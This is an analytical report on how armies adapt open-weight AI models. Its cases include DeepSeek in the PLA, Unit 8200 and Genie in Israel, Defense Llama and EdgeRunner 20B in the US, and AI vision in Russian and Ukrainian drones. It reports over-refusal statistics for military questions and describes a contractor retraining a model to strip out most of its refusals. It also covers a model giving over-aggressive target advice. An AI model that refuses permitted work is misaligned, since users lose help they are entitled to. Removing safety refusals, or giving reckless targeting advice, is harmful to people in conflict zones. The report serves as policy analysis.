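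TRS sells software for open-source intelligence and now builds on DeepSeek. Its annual report for 2024 suggests that the customers for its intelligence model include the PLA's National Defense University, its National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and "multiple defense departments". This is some of the best public evidence that a contractor has delivered a DeepSeek-based intelligence tool to the PLA. An annual report to investors is stronger evidence than a brochure, but it comes from the seller and does not show how much the customers use the product. TRS's whole open-source intelligence business brought in about $3.4 million in 2024.

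### Research papers and simulation scores

Chinese arms makers and universities have also published experiments. In 2024, two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to help train strategies for jamming enemy radar from the air. In their simulation, reward scores rose by 25–31%.

A reward score comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives points for the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more points. Because the designers decide what earns points, a higher score may not mean better military performance.

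In an invented example, an aircraft earns 10 points for every minute it stays hidden from a radar and loses 1 point for every unit of transmitter power it uses. In a ten-minute flight, it stays hidden for six minutes and uses 20 units, which gives 60 − 20 = 40 points. After more training, it still stays hidden for six minutes but uses only 10 units, which gives 60 − 10 = 50. The score has risen by 25%, but the aircraft is no harder to find. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If every flight earned a bonus of 40 points, the same improvement would raise the score from 80 to 90, an increase of only 12.5%.

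Such a score is useful for comparing two methods in the same simulator. To predict performance in war, the researchers would also need evidence that the simulated radar behaves like a real one and that the strategy still works when enemy radar operators change tactics, which they will do quickly once they notice jamming.

NORINCO's research on simulated forces, the units that a computer controls in a war game, has a similar problem. A language model can make these units more varied and easier to instruct. But if the model learned about the enemy mainly from Chinese writing, officers may train against what Chinese authors expect an American commander to do, and a win would be weak evidence that the officers could beat a real one.

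A NORINCO research institute has also patented a more ambitious design, a military intelligence system based on ChatGLM. According to Haver, the institute planned to train it on five kinds of intelligence: public sources, human informants, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. Ready-made prompts would assign the model a role, such as a battlefield analyst or a commander who must decide in real time. The institute expects the model to help at every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to judging whether the result was accurate. At that last stage, the model could be assessing its own work. Haver does not try to verify the technical claims.

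The most widely repeated claim is the one about Xi'an Technological University, that a system using DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. That is about 5 milliseconds per scenario for the machine and 17 seconds for the planners. Nobody can properly assess a battle with its own terrain and force deployments in 17 seconds, so the human figure cannot describe real planning. A language model writing only 100 tokens about each scenario would have to produce more than 20,000 tokens a second to match the machine's figure. A large group of processors could do that, but it seems likelier that ordinary simulation software did most of the calculation while DeepSeek set up the scenarios or summarised the results. Sun nevertheless cited the claim as a demonstration of what private contractors might achieve.

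### Doubts within the PLA

DeepSeek has influential supporters in the Chinese defence establishment, including authors at NUDT and at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Chengdu. Cheung and Lau quote one paper that puts DeepSeek's energy use in training about 40% below that of "GPT-4-class systems", and another that puts its size at one-eighth of GPT-4's, small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so nobody outside the company can check either comparison. DeepSeek's main models are too large for drones. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which would fill more than 300 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Only the much smaller models that DeepSeek derived from R1 could fit on a drone, and they are less capable.

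Some PLA authors are more careful. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy accept that R1 is too big for small autonomous vehicles in the field. They consider V3 more suitable but warn that it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as over-aggressive target assignments. (V3 is the same size as R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, so the experts may have meant a smaller version.) Target assignment means deciding which weapon should attack which target. An over-aggressive system might send weapons against doubtful contacts or start an attack that the commander wanted to avoid. This criticism is more telling than a foreign analyst's general warning because it comes from inside the PLA and concerns the kind of decision that command software is supposed to improve.

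Evaluators at defence research institutes also complain that response times fluctuate, that results are hard to reproduce when the network is under strain, and that tests use too few cases. The small number of cases weakens many of the favourable results. If a system makes no dangerous recommendations in 30 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and the result still applies only to situations like those in the test.

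The intelligence services worry most about invented answers. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science accept that language models can help analysts, but in 2023 they recommended introducing them gradually, measuring their effect and developing ways to trace each statement to its source. DataExa, a contractor, says in a patent application that its Qwen-based method produces fewer invented answers. Haver adds a risk more particular to China, where developers must make their models conform to Communist Party ideology. A model trained this way may give analysts the answers the Party would like to hear about a foreign country.

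Other authors object to open weights themselves, fearing exposed code, data leaks and manipulation by an enemy. The fear of manipulation is reasonable, because an opponent who knows which model the PLA uses can download it too and look for inputs that mislead it. One proposed remedy combines shared verification, watermarks to help trace material, and stricter login checks. Login checks do not prevent the model from giving bad advice to authorised users.

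Procurement has continued despite these doubts. Cheung and Lau find that the same institutions often both promote DeepSeek and warn about it, and that many authors want thorough testing and human control before they would rely on it. The public record does not show whether commanders require either.

### Evidence of use

The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. This is more informative than a journalist's failure to find one because the committees have access to classified briefings, but the public text might omit a case they know about.

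Most publicly reported uses are routine. A letter from the House Select Committee on China cites reports that the PLA has begun deploying DeepSeek in military hospitals and in units that plan defence mobilisation. A senior figure at AVIC's design institute in Shenyang, who helped develop two of China's carrier-based fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research. Cheung and Lau also mention pilot projects. None of this shows a language model influencing a decision in combat. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had few chances to use one that way.

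The State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and the official whom the Homeland Security Committee cites pointed to the procurement records. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. The records are weak evidence for the accusation because a military unit or its contractor can download the model without asking the company, as the ChatBIT team did with Meta's model.

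Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.AI, develops GLM. The House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau handles signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The public annex on the subject is less than a page long. If the channel exists, Zhipu could offer the PLA more than a download includes, such as its engineers' advice, its training data and unreleased models.

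## Adaptation by the Russian, Israeli and US militaries

Outside China, the clearest case of an army running an open-weight language model is Genie, a chatbot that Israeli officers use on a closed network. American contractors adapt Llama and gpt-oss for US forces with the developers' permission, and one contractor has published detailed tests. The evidence on Russia is weaker than it first appears.

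### Russian command software

The summary of Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says Russian developers "actively adapt" models for military use, including Llama, Qwen, the French company Mistral's models, and YOLO, a family of small vision models. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar claim about Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Neither study identifies any command software that contains one of the language models or explains how engineers built one in.

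The studies name several command systems, of which Glaz/Groza is the best described. Russian drone and artillery units were using it fairly widely by August 2025. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz, the program on the drone's controller, works out the coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun. After the first round lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. These steps rely on geometry and ballistics and do not require a language model. CSIS estimates that the system cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.

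The other systems add no evidence for the claim. ZOV Maps is a mapping program. Svod, which the defence minister announced in August 2025, is supposed to give units a shared picture of the battlefield. Ukrainian military sources told CSIS about Astra-M, which appears similar to Ukraine's Delta, but CSIS could not say whether Russia would fully deploy it. Platform-GNS, a free toolkit given to Russian defence companies for training image-recognition networks, comes closest to supporting the claim. Its developers planned to add support for large language models in 2025–2026, but CSIS does not say which models, or whether they did so.

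Bondar used Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels where engineers and volunteers discuss their work. For the second study she also interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists. These sources are good on drones, which soldiers can recover and take apart, but much poorer on software inside a closed headquarters network.

The first study's evidence on language models comes mainly from the civilian job market. By mid-2025, more than a third of Russian AI vacancies mentioned retrieval. Large companies favoured the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, while start-ups and research groups chose open-weight ones. Bondar concludes that the military "will likely pull from the same civilian stack". This forecast is reasonable, but the summary presents it as something already happening.

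The study's assessment of Russian military AI is also hard to reconcile with the summary. The study uses technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in use). It rates image recognition at 6–9 but text processing at only 1–3, and the Russian forces have no certified military text tools in operation. The summary most likely combines vision models, which Russia already uses on drones, with language models, which Bondar mostly expects it to use in the future.

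There is demand for such tools. Russian commanders spend more than 55% of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents, according to CSIS. Civilian companies could also supply people who have experience with open-weight models. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Qwen and DeepSeek together processed about 35% of the tokens on Yandex's platform for business customers in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's gpt-oss another 7.5%.

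President Putin said in November 2025 that defence must rely exclusively on AI developed in Russia, which is an obstacle to military use of foreign models. Civilian practice suggests a way around this. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes how T-Bank, a Russian bank, trained the Chinese model Qwen further on Russian text and released the results under its own name. The bank says that starting from an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost. The Russian defence ministry could treat such a model as Russian, though there is no public sign that it has done so.

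The most specific Russian case involves malware rather than command software. According to a KCSI article on Russia's AI strategy, security researchers found that APT28, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, was using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate commands for its malware. The unit sent its requests to a copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could see and block them, much as the provider of a closed model could.

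### Unit 8200's language model

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Israeli army set up a team to study military uses of generative AI. Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, first tried to get a closed model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reports that OpenAI rejected the unit's request for direct access to its model and refused to let the unit build the model into its internal offline system. The refusal kept the unit from having its own copy, but the army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud.

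Even an offline copy would not have been enough, because the language models available at the time handled standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, but not the dialects that Palestinians speak. The Jerusalem Post reports that many open-source models had the same weakness. Spoken Arabic is also scarce on the internet, so the unit could not simply collect more there.

The Guardian's story, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, says Unit 8200 trained the model on large volumes of phone calls and text messages it had intercepted. One source told +972 Magazine that the training data totalled 100 billion words of Arabic. The unit already had smaller models that transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew, which would have helped turn recordings into training text. Even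 a call asking someone to come outside was useful, because the model needed examples of ordinary speech. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, reservists who worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Israeli company AI21 Labs brought expertise that the unit had lacked.

The investigation does not establish whether the unit started from an open-weight model. The reporters write that military intelligence decided to develop its own program, which could mean training one from scratch or retraining an existing one. The amount of text fits either possibility. If each Arabic word takes about two tokens, 100 billion words make 200 billion tokens. Grogan cites a rule of thumb that efficient training takes about 20 tokens per parameter, which would make this enough for a new model of about 10 billion parameters. It would also be plenty for retraining an existing model.

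The reservists would have understood that a model trained only on phone calls and messages would perform poorly on other subjects, so starting from an existing model would have made sense. But it is only a guess that they did so, and Unit 8200's model should not count as a confirmed case of open-weight use.

The project's existence is much better established. An intelligence officer who said he led it described it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024, and three Israeli security sources confirmed it to the reporters. The unit was still training the model in the second half of that year, and the reporters could not find out whether the army had used it.

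It was meant to answer questions about individuals, such as whether two people had ever met. Sources said the unit's smaller models already helped commanders choose people to arrest in the West Bank, and one described a division commander who might simply want 100 arrests a month. An invented answer could contribute to someone's detention without charge. Israeli sources worried more about the number of arrests the technology makes possible, a problem that a more accurate model would not solve. The army replied only that professionals oversee its use of technology to ensure the greatest possible accuracy.

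### Genie

Genie is a simpler system. Wullman's *Like ChatGPT, only secret* describes it as a web page on the Israeli army's closed network where a commander types a question, such as which unit first raided Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital. The software searches operational records that update in real time, and an open-source model uses the results to write an answer with references. The army did not say which model Genie uses.

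Wullman writes that training a military model typically costs billions, and that the army avoided this expense by adding its own data to an existing model. The officer in charge, identified only as Captain D., called accuracy the biggest challenge and said that retrieval limits Genie to approved sources. This restriction is useful but does not remove the usual risks of retrieval.

A month after its launch, Genie was running in all of the army's command centres, three of which gave the developers daily feedback. The developers still called it a trial version and did not fully trust it for decisions. It had no access to logistics or medical systems. The developers expected to finish the full version within three or four months and were planning another version for military phones.

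This is stronger evidence than a tender or a patent because the army showed a working system to a reporter and said who was using it. However, the account comes almost entirely from the people who built Genie. They reported enthusiastic feedback but gave no error rate and did not say how often commanders acted on Genie's answers.

### Defense Llama and EdgeRunner

In November 2024, Meta exempted US military users from its ban on military use of Llama. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, quotes the company's announcement. Scale AI, a defence contractor in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning Llama into a product called Defense Llama, for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Oracle was adapting Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code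 and analyse data.

The announcement came days after the news about ChatBIT. Meyer remarks that Meta was allowing American contractors to do much the same thing that the Chinese researchers had done without permission. Permission makes little difference to the engineering, but it protects the contractor from a licence dispute and makes it easier to ask the developer for help. The announcement described Scale's intended uses but gave no test results, so it doesn't show how well Defense Llama plans operations.

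EdgeRunner 20B, the military version of gpt-oss-20b, is much better documented. FitzGerald and colleagues built it into a program that runs on a soldier's own computer. The user can select a document, ask a question and follow links from the answer to the source, so the system combines fine-tuning with retrieval.

The company overstates performance on military tasks when it advertises it as equal to GPT-5's, as the results at the highest reasoning effort show. The percentages below are calculated from the company's published figures.

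| Test set | Questions | EdgeRunner 20B's errors compared with GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 35% fewer |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 69% more |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 9% fewer, which could be chance |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer |

The medical result matters most, because medics cut off from the network are among those who most need a model that works offline. The company withholds the actual scores, so it is hard to tell how serious the gap is. An increase of 69% could mean five wrong answers in 100 instead of three, or 51 instead of 30. The questions are also secret, although American service members and defence officials can ask to audit them.

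Speed is another limitation. FitzGerald and colleagues found that the average answer was 2,625 tokens long, including the model's reasoning. They measured gpt-oss-20b at 95 tokens a second on a powerful MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air, so an average answer takes about 28 seconds on the Pro and almost two minutes on the Air. The company considers this fast enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for looking up a maintenance procedure, but it is too slow for someone treating a wound.

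Fine-tuning also left OpenAI's refusals almost unchanged. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might classify as unsafe. The original gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of them. EdgeRunner 20B, which had learned about military matters from 1.6 million training records, refused 96.7%.

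These rates are far higher than the 5.1% or less that Li and colleagues found for open-weight models in *WARBENCH*, mainly because the veterans deliberately chose questions likely to provoke a refusal. Neither test measures how often models would refuse a soldier's requests in everyday use.

The choice of base model can make a large difference to refusal rates. EdgeRunner's other military model, based on Mistral Small 3.2, refused only 33.8% of the veterans' questions. The company did not report a result for the unmodified Mistral model, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the base model and how much from fine-tuning. EdgeRunner also altered its 20B model to lower its refusal rate to 29.0%, which reduced its performance on other military tasks by an average of 2%.

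None of this shows that American troops rely on the models. Carahsoft, which resells software to public bodies, offers EdgeRunner's products, but that shows only that they are for sale. The best-publicised American deployments of 2026 used closed models. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that in August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its main AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini. ChatGPT is approved there only for unclassified work.

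### The cases compared

| Case | Base model | Method | Developer's permission | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian command software | Mistral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek mentioned, none tied to a system | Not known | None known | A forecast from civilian practice |
| APT28 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Requests to a hosted copy | None known | Security researchers identified the model in an operation |
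| Unit 8200's model | Not known | Training on intercepted Arabic | OpenAI refused an offline version of its own model | A public lecture and three security sources, but no confirmed use |
| Genie | Open-source models, not named | Retrieval from operational records | Not known | Officers described a trial version in use |
| Defense Llama | Llama | Fine-tuning | Meta agreed | The developer's announcement |
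| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | Fine-tuning and retrieval | OpenAI's public licence allows it | The company's own tests and a reseller's offer |

Genie, the case with the best evidence of use by an army, relies on retrieval, the least demanding method of adaptation. A small team can replace the model without changing the database. No public evidence suggests that an army must fine-tune a model before officers find it useful.

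EdgeRunner 20B has the best-documented engineering, and it comes from a company seeking customers. Armies have less reason to publish, so the detailed papers on EdgeRunner 20B do not show that the United States is ahead of Israel in using such models, and may not show that EdgeRunner 20B is more widely used than Defense Llama.

### Why armed forces want the weights

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for militaries to run AI on their own systems. Anyone who sees an army's queries can learn which villages, ships or people interest it. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, told +972 Magazine that a security agency cannot work with a service like ChatGPT and must run AI on a system disconnected from other networks. Officials from US European Command, OpenAI and Scale AI made a similar case for smaller local models in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025).

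Software that an army runs on its own devices can still leak secrets. Russian soldiers used AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, to mark targets and artillery positions. In early 2025 a version with hidden spyware circulated among them and sent out their locations and files. An army that downloads a model or the software to run it has to make sure that nobody has tampered with either.

Having the weights also lets a unit keep using a model when an enemy jams or destroys its connection. But a laptop can run only a fairly small model, and small models can give poor advice. In *WARBENCH*, models of three to four billion parameters complied with the laws of war in only 31–38.5% of the cases where a legal constraint applied, compared with 75.6–92% for the large ones. The most common violation was disproportionate force. Li and colleagues did not test EdgeRunner 20B, which is several times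 larger than those small models and may do better. A headquarters with its own servers can avoid much of the problem by running a bigger model.

Local models can be cheaper too. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated that, at the prices of late 2025, a soldier who asked GPT-5 25 questions each working day would cost $249 a year, while a program that checked incoming information every minute would cost $14,454. Their comparison treats each extra query on a local machine as free, which leaves out electricity, maintenance and hardware. But the difference is large enough to matter for software that runs all day.

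The third main reason militaries use open-weight models is that the supplier cannot veto how a military uses them. Unit 8200 did not get the offline system it wanted because OpenAI refused, and Microsoft later withdrew some of its services from an Israeli military unit. The Pentagon asked AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models, a demand that Semafor describes as a sticking point in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

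A developer of closed models could install its model on an army's isolated servers, where the army's questions would stay private and the model would work without the internet. But the developer could refuse to supply the model, as OpenAI did with Unit 8200, or forbid the army to retrain it. An army may need to retrain a model that does not understand the local dialect or refuses to answer soldiers' questions. If the army holds the weights, it can do this without sending its secret data to anyone.

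A developer's veto over military use is less of a threat to the Pentagon than to most armies because American companies want the Pentagon's business. OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon bars unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information and places security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers alongside government staff. The limits on monitoring and domestic policing largely follow existing law. OpenAI's staff may be a more practical check, since they could notice misuse that the agreement does not cover. Mistral and Alibaba have no such staff present when an army downloads one of their models.

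Russia has no such bargaining power with American developers, so published weights are more useful to it. But the United States also benefits from having models that several contractors can adapt. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* treats the argument over open models as a test of how regulating a commercial market could affect defence production. Restrictions meant to keep models from foreign armies could also leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

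## Target recognition and drone swarms

Drones that recognise targets usually run small vision models, and anyone can download the most popular ones. Ukrainian examiners have recovered Russian drones with computers powerful enough to run such models, and say they found target types listed in one drone's software. No public account of these drones mentions a language model. Language models appear mainly in Chinese plans for commanding swarms, where the evidence is much weaker.

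### From camera to flight control

The camera on a self-guiding drone sends perhaps 30 images a second to an object detector. The detector searches each image for the things it was trained to recognise, and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each one it finds, such as "truck, 0.87". A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, so that the software follows a single moving truck. The flight controller then steers the drone to keep the box in the centre of the image.

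The software steers the drone with simple geometry. If the image is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a box 80 pixels to the right of the centre means the target is about 8 degrees to the right, and the drone turns towards it. The software repeats this for every image. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers about 70 centimetres between images, so the software can correct small errors before they matter.

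A drone does not need a detector if a person chooses the target. The basic version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, works this way. According to Bondar, the operator locks onto a target and the software follows it by contrast and movement, without identifying it as a tank or a lorry. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone keeps following the target. A person still decides to attack, although news reports often call this "AI targeting".

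When software has to find the target itself, it needs a detector, and detection errors matter much more. If a detector gave a false alarm in one image out of 10,000, a ten-minute flight at 30 images a second would produce 18,000 images and about two false alarms. Engineers can require the detector to find the same object in several images in a row, which removes most random errors. This helps less with a tractor that looks like an armoured vehicle, because it will probably look like one in the next image too.

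### Small, old and easy to retrain

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is the best-known family of open object detectors. Many earlier detectors examined thousands of parts of an image separately. YOLO processes the whole image in one pass and predicts boxes and labels at many positions at once. The software then discards weak predictions and duplicates. The single pass makes YOLO fast enough for live video on cheap hardware.

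Joseph Redmon, who led the development of the first versions of YOLO, announced in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. His decision did not affect the models already in circulation, and other developers continued the series. The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 a few months later.

A common version of YOLOv5 has about 7 million parameters, which take up 14 megabytes at 16 bits each. The model was released in 2020, but its age hardly matters for military use because tanks still look much the same, and engineers have had years to learn its faults and make it run on small computers.

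The standard YOLOv5 models recognise 80 everyday categories, including people, cars and trucks. To add a type of armoured vehicle, an engineer collects perhaps a few thousand images, draws a box around each vehicle and trains the model further. The model has already learned to pick out edges, shapes and textures, so the further training can take a few hours on one graphics card. An army at war gets new images for this training from its drones every day.

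The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that automates this cycle. It collects and checks a customer's drone images, retrains the recognition models and sends them back to the drones. It comes in versions for air bases, headquarters and field units. Bondar found no public confirmation that Kronshtadt's own drones use AI on board, so Mushtra-E is better evidence of what the company can build than of what Russian forces use.

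Arms makers do not depend on open models for target recognition. The Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, has an aid that takes over in the last seconds of an attack. One operator called it "Ira", a name Bondar traced to IRRA, software that the drone's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, also uses on civilian drones to inspect energy infrastructure. A company with its own images and engineers could train a replacement for YOLO. The open model mainly saves time and money, which matters most to small workshops.

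### What examiners found in Russian drones

The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a warhead of about 3 kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* dates its first known use in combat to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. That June, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published details of the drone's parts and said it could search for and select targets on its own.

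The Zaporizhzhia drones are a newer version of the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 one of them exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. The investigation relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

| Drone | What examiners found | What they infer | What remains open |
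|---|---|---|---|
| V2U, up to July 2025 | Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, camera, laser rangefinder, storage drive and mobile-network modem | The software selects targets, and the drones recognise one another by their wing colours | Whether an operator chose the targets through the modem |
| V2U, October and November 2025 | Onboard computer but no modem | The drone flies and attacks without an operator | Which detector it runs, and whether it chooses between targets |
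| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Jetson Orin, camera, no antenna, and unencrypted terrain images and code | The software chose the final target from types it was trained to recognise | Which detector it runs, and how reliably it works |

A Jetson is a small computer that Nvidia sells for robots and cameras. It can easily run a detector, but a drone that carries a Jetson does not necessarily run one. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that many defence companies, including Helsing and Skydio, use Jetsons. The V2U may also need one just to navigate. The HUR thinks that the drone compares its camera view with stored images of the terrain to find its way when jamming blocks satellite navigation.

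Published accounts differ even on the hardware. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the HUR as saying that the Jetson sits on a Leetop A203 minicomputer, while Long War Journal and Bondar give the model as A603. The discrepancy hardly affects what the drone can do, since the sources agree on the Jetson, but it is a reason to treat less visible details with caution.

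Bondar writes that the V2U "reportedly" runs YOLOv5, and that it recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion rather than by classifying them. These claims are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 assigns a class to every object it detects. The second claim better fits the Molniya's simpler lock-on. YOLOv5 is a plausible choice for the V2U, but the public evidence does not establish that its makers used it.

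The best-known V2U attack is also inconclusive evidence that the drones can choose their own targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has examined recovered drones, reported that seven of them attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. By his account, they detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived. Bondar treats this as a sign that the drones chose their targets and made decisions as a group. But V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in the following two months still had modems, and Long War Journal notes that an operator could fly such a drone manually over the mobile network, so a person may have picked the targets.

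The same doubt applies to the swarm. Bondar says that the V2Us may recognise one another by the colours on their wings, but calls this an inference. Long War Journal presumes that they could also communicate by mobile network or Wi-Fi. The colours show only that somebody wanted to tell the drones apart. Flying in a circle does not require much intelligence either. If each drone keeps a fixed distance from its neighbours and turns when they turn, the group will look coordinated even if no program plans its movements.

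The missing modems are stronger evidence, because nobody can steer a drone that cannot receive commands. But a drone can fly without an operator and still not select its own target, as a cruise missile does when it flies to fixed coordinates. To show that software selects the target, examiners need to know what the drone was programmed to detect.

Examiners of a Russian drone used at Zaporizhzhia report that its computer's contents were unencrypted and that the code showed which types of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that these included propane tanks. The examiners believe that an operator directed the drone to a particular petrol station and that the software picked the final target there. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of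 which transmitted radio signals.

This is the best public evidence so far of a Russian drone choosing its own target, but most of it comes from one side in the war. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The examiners have not published the code, so outsiders cannot check the list of targets or tell whether the detector came from an open model.

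The deaths may not have resulted from faulty recognition. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building next to the petrol station and exploded before it reached its target. A better detector would not have prevented that, and it would not have made an attack on propane tanks at a petrol station safe for the people there.

Examiners have also found Nvidia Jetson computers in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Nvidia says that it does not sell them in Russia and cannot track every resale. YOLO's developers are even less able to track their model, because a copied file has no serial number for examiners to trace.

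### Ukraine's drones and the doubts of 2025

Ukrainian companies are more open about using open vision models. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study, draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It describes companies that build on open-source vision software and train small models on small datasets, which they can update quickly as the enemy changes its camouflage. They sell the result as a module that fits many types of drone and consists of a small chip, software and sometimes a camera. Some training images come from social media, and the defence ministry lets companies train on selected military data in a protected environment.

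Ukrainian companies encrypt their finished software because Russia can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks. An open model therefore becomes a closed product once they have adapted it. The examiners at Zaporizhzhia could read the Russian code only because its makers had not encrypted it.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. If attempts succeed independently, a unit needs on average five to ten drones for one success at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. This agrees with the study's estimate that one or two drones can now replace eight or nine. But the figures come from people who make or use the drones, and they count a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success. They also measure how well drones reach a target that a person has chosen, not how well software would choose one.

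Claims about recognition range vary widely. CSIS gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A Ukrainian developer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both may be right, because the range depends heavily on the camera. With the 640-pixel camera in the earlier example, a 7-metre tank fills about 13 pixels at 300 metres and only 4 at 1 kilometre, too few for almost any detector. A zoom lens or a sharper sensor solves that problem but adds weight and cost to a single-use drone.

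*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) concluded that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale. It cites a developer who called machine vision "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. A video from January 2024 showed a Lancet drone locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris. Both armies had turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam and which need no AI.

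Part of this assessment is now out of date. Bondar reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet, and every mass-produced type of Molniya now includes basic AI functions. Lock-on has therefore spread widely, helped by the Molniya's low price, which began at about $300 per drone.

The institute's doubts are more convincing for drones that choose their own targets. Meduza reported in August 2026 that both armies were still experimenting with them. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing its own in Crimea. Such drones may have killed people earlier. Toggweiler reported in *Ukraine*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test two years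 earlier.

The V2U is the main exception. The institute itself cited a report that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day in May 2025. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, more than twice the number of Lancets launched that September. Either the V2U was already in fairly wide use or the estimate was too high. If many of those drones were still connected to an operator by modem, the number is weak evidence of autonomous targeting. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted in July 2026 that no independent source had confirmed Ukraine's description of the V2U as an AI weapon.

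Ukraine's official practice is to keep a person in charge of decisions to attack, but several of its projects move towards letting software make them. In May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up announced the first autonomous missions of GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Fedorov said that a Ukrainian "mother drone" with the same range could find and strike targets by itself. Operators can easily lose radio contact at that distance, which makes autonomous targeting more useful but also makes it harder for a person to correct the software's decisions.

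### What a language model adds to a swarm

A language model is too slow to steer a drone, but it can turn an order into tasks. A commander with eight drones might type, "Search the wood east of the river, stay away from the village and keep two drones back." The model converts this into a search area, a forbidden area and a reserve of two. An ordinary program then divides the wood into six sectors and gives one to each remaining drone. It can compare all 720 possible pairings of drones and sectors in milliseconds.

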